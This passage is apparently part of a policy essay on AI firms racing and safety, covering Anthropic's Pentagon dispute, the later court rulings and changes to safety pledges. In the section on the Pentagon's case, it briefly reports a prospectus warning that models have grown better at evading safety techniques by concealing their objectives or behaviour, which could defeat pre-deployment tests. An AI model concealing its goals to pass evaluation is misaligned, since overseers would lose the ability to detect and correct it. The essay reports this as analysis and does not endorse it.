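Here κ is how much a month's lead improves a firm's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the firms have at stake. With three firms, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the racing firm wants a reduction of about 8.3 percent, 33 times what the common rule requires. When they race, the three firms get through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a 6 percent chance under the common rule.

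These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing firms would put half their computing power into making models more capable. The results therefore can't show that firms are racing. They also depend on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, a much smaller gain.

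### Who signed after Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon resembles the contract game. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic insisted on its two restrictions against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, shortly after the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work.

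| Firm | Agreement | Permitted use | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 27 February 2026 | "All lawful purposes" | No mass domestic surveillance, direction of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions; runs only in the cloud |
| xAI (SpaceX) | By late April 2026 | Similar terms | None known |
| Google | Late April 2026 | "Any lawful government purpose" | Language on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons; no veto over lawful operations |
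| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Reflection | Announced 1 May 2026 | "Lawful operational use" | None known for any of the four by name |
| Oracle | Added after the 1 May announcement | "Lawful operational use" | None known |

The date of xAI's agreement is uncertain. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* puts it in March, but it also puts OpenAI's in March, which is slightly too late. The May announcement also changed less than it seemed to. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its part was its existing agreement. Amazon and Microsoft had long worked on classified systems.

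Whether OpenAI gave up any restriction is disputed. OpenAI (2026) claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. Tech Policy Press found this puzzling because two of OpenAI's three limits appeared to be the same demands that Anthropic's talks had failed over.

OpenAI's best argument is that it has other protections besides a contract term. Its models run only in the cloud, its own staff stay involved, and it controls the safeguards that make a model refuse requests. On this basis, OpenAI said it was confident that the department could not use its models to power autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. If the safeguards work, they could protect the public better than a written restriction, because the supplier might never discover that the restriction had been violated.

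Critics focus on the contract's wording. In *Perfectly Transparent*, the pseudonymous blogger drew337494 quotes a clause that lets the department use the system for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law and established oversight, and argues that OpenAI never quite prohibits the uses it says it opposes. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* calls the company's claim about surveillance misleading at best. A limit that only repeats the law disappears when the law changes or government lawyers interpret it more generously. Anthropic wanted its restrictions to apply even to lawful uses.

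There is also some evidence that the military did not want models that refuse. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes records, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, showing that the military sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A low refusal rate could mean only that the model no longer refuses harmless questions about weapons, or it could weaken the safeguards OpenAI's argument depends on. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing how the model behaves on classified networks.

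Google accepted looser terms two months later. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), OpenAI retains "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, while Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Tom's Hardware reports that the contract says the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, so it would have little power to enforce these limits. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal.

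This sequence fits the contract game, in which each firm that gives in makes it harder for the rest to refuse. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that after one partner would not work on the department's terms, the department made sure it had several others. By 31 August, three competing models were available to the department's staff, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

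The order of events doesn't prove that rivalry caused the concessions. Google had dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons a year earlier, so it may have had little objection to the uses it allowed. Some of the firms also kept limits. Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Newsmax, citing an unnamed source, reports that one of the seven agreements announced on 1 May requires human oversight when AI systems act autonomously or semi-autonomously. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to all AI companies and told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation, and it would have had little reason to do either if it wanted only to take a rival's contract.

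### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Three days before OpenAI announced its agreement, Anthropic loosened one of its safety commitments. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, the company had pledged to pause developing and releasing more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, omits this pledge. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports.

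Anthropic's defence is that the danger to the public depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful firm stops while others continue, the firms with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful firm can no longer do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic (2026) adds that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the US government had moved slowly on safety, and that one firm could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Its example is RAND's security level 5, which RAND says will probably require help from national security agencies.

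The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace an escape clause through the policy's earlier versions. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if a competitor was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would pause. They prefer an openly explained change to a promise that Anthropic would break when keeping it became burdensome. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered costly safeguards or a pause.

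They still see a loss, because a pause would have shown governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and a report justifying the release of a risky model will not have the same effect. Other firms that copied the original policy may now weaken theirs. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticises the company for abandoning many of its commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

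Anthropic replaced the pledge with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their overall level of protection and delay as needed. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard at comparable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

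The starting point matters in such a policy. Under the old version, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not keep up. Under the new one, it begins with a lower standard and raises it if rivals do. Two firms following the old rule could both stay strict indefinitely, but under the new rule each can wait for the other to raise its standard first. The second condition is also hard to meet because it covers every competitor with such a model. If there were four competitors, each with an independent 80 percent chance of qualifying, the chance that all four would qualify is only about 41 percent.

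Anthropic resisted pressure from its rivals over the military contract in the same week that it gave way to that pressure on pausing. One possible explanation is the difference in how much money was at stake. The Pentagon's 2025 award was small beside Anthropic's commercial revenue, although the wider exclusion that followed put more at risk. A long pause would have threatened the commercial business itself. Firms may be able to keep restrictions on particular uses long after competition has made delay too expensive.

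### Signs of restraint

Competitors sometimes copy each other's precautions. Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar ones, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies in all that have followed Anthropic. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". However, publishing a framework demands little of a company compared with delaying a product, so the pattern is weaker evidence that rivals would copy more demanding precautions.

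In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that AI firms admit outside evaluators into their operations, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and support global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported.

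The replies fit the pattern of the safety frameworks. OpenAI quickly matched the step that would delay it least, and no firm committed to slowing down. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had earlier suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulatory input. Gan's model gives this view some support. When one of three firms in the model cuts its capability research almost to nothing, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the same limit would achieve if it bound all three firms.

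On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't limit how fast firms can go, so Gan expects it not to change the race. In his model, better safety work also encourages firms to go faster. Raising every firm's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power lowers the risk from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety effort under a common rule, the risk would be 4 percent.

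### Coordination and antitrust law

A few firms can reach an agreement more easily than many can. Fewer have to consent, each can watch the others more closely, and each has a larger share of the business to lose if the agreement collapses. The rise in the required discount factor from 0.4 to 0.55 shows the last effect. Antitrust authorities distrust concentrated markets partly because the same conditions help firms agree on higher prices.

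AI companies could relieve competitive pressure by agreeing on the limits they require in government contracts, but American law may forbid such an agreement. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and it has no general exception for good motives. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for a ban on competitive bidding. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic jointly refused to sell to the Pentagon without a ban on mass surveillance, the government could compare them to those lawyers. The companies could answer that they were not asking for money, and a court might then weigh the agreement's benefits against its harm to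 competition.

Agreements on technical safety have a better chance of surviving antitrust review. Gan points to Justice Department guidance that applies a balancing test, known as the rule of reason, to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting. He would treat standards for safety or the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. A joint delay is hard to classify, because agreeing to train models more slowly also means agreeing to release new products later. The signatories of the White House accord plan to meet regularly to set standards, and Gan cites a law firm's warning that even this may raise antitrust concerns.

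The firms have two safer options. Each can decide on its own to match a rival's restriction, since the Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade applies only to agreements. Anthropic's competitor commitments take this form, although a firm that publicly offers to do whatever its rivals do could attract suspicion of collusion. The firms can also lobby the government together for a rule that binds them all, which American law generally protects. This works poorly for restrictions on military use, because the government would have to make the rule and is also the customer that objects to it.

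### Does concentration reduce racing?

In all three models, fewer firms mean more restraint. The figures for *Racing to the Precipice* assume that teams are fully hostile and know each other's capabilities, with μ = 2.

| Number of firms | Discount factor needed in the contract game | Disaster risk, *Racing to the Precipice* | Catastrophe risk, Gan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None needed | 0% | 6% |
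| 2 | 0.40 | 42% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 53% | 75% |

Most of the improvement comes from removing the last rival. Merging three firms into two still leaves a serious race in both models of AI development, and in the contract game the agency can still buy from another firm. The Pentagon's experience is consistent with this. Few frontier firms supply its classified networks, yet OpenAI was ready to replace Anthropic immediately.

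Gan's result also depends on how danger grows with the number of firms. The main version of his model holds the industry's total hazard constant at a given level of research, so each firm's share shrinks as more join. If each firm instead adds a fixed hazard, the incentive from the prize is strongest with three firms and weakens as more join. Individual firms may then race less, although total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

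The number of firms may also matter less than the gap in their capabilities. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its margin over the second team. A market with one strong leader and several weak followers could therefore be safer than one with two equal firms. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index does not measure this gap, because a firm with small sales can have a model almost as good as the leader's. Similarly, Anthropic's policy commits the company to delay unilaterally only when it is clearly ahead.

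The industry's recent history doesn't settle the matter. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* estimates that the concentration index fell by more than half in the three years to early 2026. During roughly the same period, many firms adopted their first safety frameworks, and then Anthropic weakened its own. Much else changed in those years, including the models' abilities and the government's attitude to regulation, so no one can isolate the effect of concentration.

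Foreign competition limits how much concentrated ownership can slow AI development. Even if every American frontier firm merged, the new company would still compete with DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers, so an agreement to slow down would have to include China. Chinese developers matter much less for restrictions on how AI is used, because the Pentagon will not buy from them. An agreement to keep AI out of mass surveillance would need only the few American firms that can supply classified networks.

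## Pressure from government as buyer and regulator

A firm that keeps its usage restrictions can lose a contract to a rival, but a government can also hurt the rest of the firm's business, because it regulates the firm and pays many of its other customers. The contract game leaves this out. Suppose giving in would cost a firm 150 instead of 60. The firm would refuse, since refusing leaves it 50 better off whatever its rival does. But if the expected cost of punishment is more than 50, it gives in. If the penalty is 1,000, the chance of punishment only has to be above 5 percent, so the threat can work even if the courts would probably strike the penalty down. Anthropic faced a threat of this kind in February 2026 and still refused.

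### How a contract dispute became a ban

The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic in the order, issued on 27 August. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the War Department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, and Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, one of the four with a $200 million ceiling, was to run for two years.

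Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic cannot see what the department asks Claude to do and has no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

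In autumn 2025 the Defense Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. From early December, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft clauses. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

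Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's capabilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise the department would either designate the company a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions, on the basis that it was essential to national security.

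Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced the designation in his own post. He also banned every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would prevent a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounting.

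Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. Other agencies had already begun to act on Trump's order. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the border agencies, told staff to block Claude for all its users, and the National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to an agreement.

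| Measure | Whom it affected | Position on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | All federal agencies | Ruled unlawful; agencies may not carry it out |
| Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic, 27 February | All companies that do business with the military | Struck down |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, 3 March | Suppliers for the department's national security systems | Struck down |
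| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, 3 March | Suppliers and subcontractors on the department's contracts | Upheld; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

### The interim rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two laws have different routes of appeal. Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under that Act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic brought its other claims in Lin's court in San Francisco.

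On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) quotes her rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. The injunction left the department free to stop using Claude. Michael nevertheless complained that the ruling would disrupt military operations, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities*. The government appealed a week later but did not ask for an emergency stay.

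On 8 April, D.C. Circuit judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao declined to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary and docket, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a financial loss to a single company against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". The order did not settle whether the designation was lawful, but it already described a refusal by Anthropic as the impetus for the designation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) shows. Through the summer, civilian agencies could buy Claude, while the Pentagon could still exclude it.

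The three judges heard arguments on 19 May. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas and Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the label. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box." Henderson called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). Of the many briefs outside groups filed, the docket lists only one as supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included former heads of the military departments, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

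### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Section 3252 dates from when Congress was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code in military systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read the law as directed against covert acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, and she saw no articulable reason to suspect that it would secretly damage Claude. In her view, asking awkward questions or insisting on contract terms does not make a supplier an adversary.

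The department set out its whole rationale in a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic answered that a deployed model is static, that the company cannot access it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The government offered no evidence against this. It stopped relying on Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. It also conceded that Claude is in itself no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its case rested only on distrust of the company.

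Lin found several procedural faults as well. The regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. He dated it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. The law also requires the secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth wrote to Congress that no such measures were available but did not discuss any.

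To win its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for them. Lin found that motive in the government's own statements. Hegseth accused Anthropic of arrogance and sanctimonious rhetoric in his post, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was increasingly hostile in the press.

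The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the restrictions had been in force for two years while the department praised Claude and cleared the company for classified work. She also found no mention of a supply-chain risk from before the dispute became public.

Courts apply a more lenient test when the government acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that this test did not apply here, because ordering other companies to shun a supplier goes far beyond ending a contract. She added that Anthropic would win under the lenient test too.

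On due process, Lin found that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. The government therefore owed the company notice and a chance to reply beforehand unless there was an emergency, and it had not shown one. Given that chance, Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about its access to deployed models.

The government won on a few points. Lin rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for some agencies that had taken no action or only provisional steps.

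### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one, in an opinion by Katsas. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority found it enough that Claude could fail the department in an operation, and did not require malice.

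According to a law-firm alert published by Mondaq, the majority thought Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after deployment. This makes much of Lin's technical finding irrelevant. Keeping the model static and out of the supplier's reach helps protect against a hostile supplier tampering with it in use, but if training has made Claude refuse certain orders, it will go on refusing them.

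The majority relied on two incidents that look less serious in Lin's order. In one, Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. Lin identifies the agency as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and says Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. In the other, according to Steptoe's account of the ruling, Anthropic asserted that a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. In what appears to be the same incident, Lin says an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude while talking with a contractor. Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection.

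The majority agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the department had acted against the company, but saw no connection between the two. In the majority's view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential, and was entitled to do so. On due process, the majority found that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the decision. The department had not followed the Act's rules on notice before an exclusion, but the court treated this as a harmless error. The court also accepted that no less restrictive measure was available.

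Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 Act as requiring the same malicious intent as section 3252, and so would have found the designation unlawful. The wording gives both sides some support. The Act covers a risk from "any person", which is broader than "an adversary". But the acts it lists begin with sabotage, which is always deliberate, so "otherwise manipulate", at the end of the list, could also mean only deliberate acts. On the majority's reading, ordinary training, safeguards and contract restrictions can count as manipulation if they risk denying the government a function it needs.

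### Why the courts disagreed

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2011 defence authorisation act | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is malice required? | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the majority; yes, according to Henderson |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
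| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

The two rulings on malice are compatible because they concern different laws. The D.C. Circuit held that the law before it did not require a bad motive. As Steptoe points out, the court did not dispute Lin's reading of section 3252 or her finding that Anthropic had no such motive.

Both courts were applying the First Amendment, so the statutes don't explain why they disagreed about speech. They disagreed partly because Lin's case included Trump's order and Hegseth's ban, which went much further than a contract dispute could justify and were full of political insults, whereas the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the section 4713 designation. But Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, and the cases rested on the same facts and record, so the judges evidently read his motives differently. Michael's memo supports both readings, because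 it lists Anthropic's contract terms and its behaviour in the press among the things that had raised the risk.

Party loyalty is an incomplete explanation. President Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, but George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

The disagreement about notice is harder to explain. Lin relied heavily on *Hesai*, a D.C. Circuit decision of 18 August about a company the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The court said it could not presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. Five weeks later, the panel in Anthropic's case held that a lack of advance notice was harmless.

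### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, Foretek (2026) reported for Law360. The full court had not acted by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that it would probably rehear the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. These cases are suggestive at best, because they do not show how often the full court leaves such rulings in place.

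The exclusion that remains in force is much narrower than Hegseth's original ban. According to Mondaq, it applies contract by contract, so a military supplier can still use Claude in unrelated work but must be ready to document the separation. By 19 October the department had not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contracting database, a step Steptoe considers necessary for applying the exclusion broadly. But the department has suggested that contractors may not use Claude on certain systems even outside their military contracts, a restriction that may exceed its powers under the Act. Given this uncertainty, a cautious contractor might stop using Claude altogether.

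### The Pentagon's case

Voters choose the president, Congress makes the laws on surveillance and weapons, and courts enforce them. A supplier that forbids a lawful military activity is making defence policy although nobody elected it. Amodei conceded part of this when he said that the department makes military decisions, not private companies. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the argument for the America First Policy Institute, whose fellow filed the only brief supporting the government. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

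The Pentagon also has a practical argument. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly and causing important operations to fail. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but a unit under attack might not have time to call, and an executive who answered would be making a military decision.

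Testing a model beforehand may not solve the problem, since it can behave well in every test and still refuse in a situation nobody foresaw. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning in the company's prospectus that gives the department some support: Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. Such concealment could also defeat the department's tests, which Lin partly relied on. An article on Lawfare, a national security law site, predicted serious legal trouble for the government but agreed that Claude raises some worrying questions about its vendor's reliability.

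The practical argument, however, applies to every frontier model. OpenAI kept full discretion over its safety mechanisms in its Pentagon agreement, so its models could also refuse during an operation. Accepting "all lawful purposes", as OpenAI did and Anthropic did not, does not ensure that a supplier's model will comply. It is better evidence of how the supplier would respond to a complaint afterwards.

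### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argues that a supplier may turn down terms, and that the government can then buy from someone else. It does not claim a right to Pentagon contracts. *Notice & Comment*, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observes that the department passed over the ordinary ways of changing suppliers for a rarely used statute. The government replied that ending its own contracts with Anthropic would not remove Claude from other contractors' products. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules seem to deal with risky subcontractors too, and that Michael's memo had never mentioned the problem.

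The government's conduct also fits poorly with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, and Michael tried to close a deal the day after the designation. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity work. Amodei discussed possible collaboration with White House officials, and according to press reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency began deploying the model. An intelligence agency would be unlikely to do this if it thought the supplier might sabotage its products.

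According to Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, Anthropic also says that the case affects every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes. At a hearing on 30 July, covered live in Parloff's *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. By her account, the government's lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no. Trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment.

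The Pentagon's argument is a good reason for it to stop buying Claude, and arguably to keep Claude out of military contracts altogether. It is not a reason for the Treasury to stop using Claude, or for a military supplier to stop using it in unrelated work. The government conceded in court that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on such dealings. Anthropic's argument also has a gap, because there are so few suppliers that if all of them refused the same lawful use, an elected government could not obtain it from anyone. That has not happened, because several other firms accepted the Pentagon's terms.

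### Other means of pressure

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them first. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Act by 27 February. It is uncertain whether the government could have used the Act to remove Anthropic's restrictions. The regulations generally let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was such a term. But the restrictions were only contractual, so the department would not have needed any change to Claude. An order to lift them would have been easier to defend than an order to retrain the model.

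In summer 2026 the government also placed export restrictions on Anthropic's models and later lifted them. Export restrictions cut off foreign customers who have nothing to do with the Pentagon, so they threaten a different part of the business than an exclusion does. They can also be harder to challenge, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law Lin used to strike down the section 3252 designation. A firm could still bring constitutional claims. Lifting a restriction may not undo all the damage, since foreign customers have learned that their access depends on the US government.

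Officials can also apply ordinary rules more strictly to a firm they dislike. Anthropic needs a security clearance and approvals for its cloud services to do government work, and an agency could delay either without giving a political reason. Selective enforcement is harder to fight in court than the February measures. Lin inferred the government's motive largely from what Trump, Hegseth and Michael had written, and more discreet officials would leave less evidence. The department could also enforce Hegseth's ban, Lin noted, by quietly declining future contracts with companies that ignored it, and those companies might never learn why.

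Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. A president would have difficulty nationalising the company alone, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Congress could pass a law to do it, but the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners. The founders' control of the stockholder vote would not protect them from such a law.

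### What helped Anthropic refuse, and what it cost

Ownership probably made it easier for Anthropic to refuse, although the evidence is thin. The company was still private in February 2026, so no public stockholders could sell their shares on the day of Trump's post. Its directors could also cite their public-benefit duty. Anthropic told the court that giving up the two restrictions would erode the purpose for which its founders had started it.

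Lin's order describes Amodei conducting the negotiations and announcing the refusal, and it describes no role for the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, and it signed, so the legal form evidently left management free to choose either way. Anthropic's commercial customers may have mattered more than its charter, because they provided most of its revenue. If Anthropic had sold only to the military, it could hardly have afforded to refuse, even with the same trust and founders.

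The only figures for the cost of refusing come from Anthropic, which had reason to make its losses look large because it was asking for an injunction. It told Lin that if all the measures took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the department, or multiple billions of dollars in 2026 alone. Even $2 billion, the least that "multiple billions" could mean, would be ten times the ceiling of its July 2025 agreement. It would be about 6 percent of Anthropic's 2026 revenue if the company matched its first-half revenue of $16.3 billion in the second half.

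According to Reuters, Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions in lost business. The government argued that the company's rising revenue and valuation showed it had suffered little. Lin replied that the growth came after her injunction had restored Anthropic's position, so it couldn't show what would have happened without the injunction. Smaller effects are easier to confirm. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the ban, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

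Some of the damage may last whatever the courts decide. Nolan reports that the prospectus warns of significant reputational harm even if Anthropic wins, and of customers delaying purchases, deciding not to buy, or demanding extra contractual protection. Public stockholders now bear part of these losses.

Anthropic's refusal has also changed the law for its competitors. Lin's ruling makes it riskier for a government to blacklist a supplier for criticising it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling, if it stands, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier because its model might refuse an order, even if the supplier means no harm. OpenAI and Google also train their models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could exclude them on the same grounds if they later objected to a military use.

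## When security agencies depend on a few suppliers

Hegseth ordered the military to stop using Claude on 27 February 2026, and the Pentagon announced that it had done so on 5 October, 220 days later. During that time, American forces kept using the model in the war against Iran. Economists use the term "switching cost" for the money, time and capability a customer loses by replacing a supplier. When that cost is higher, a customer will put up with more before leaving.

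### How dependence forms

Dependence on a model can begin with accreditation, the official approval software needs to run on a classified network. Claude was the first frontier model to get it. In early March it was still the only one on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, so analysts had only one possible supplier of a frontier model for classified work. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated in Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months.

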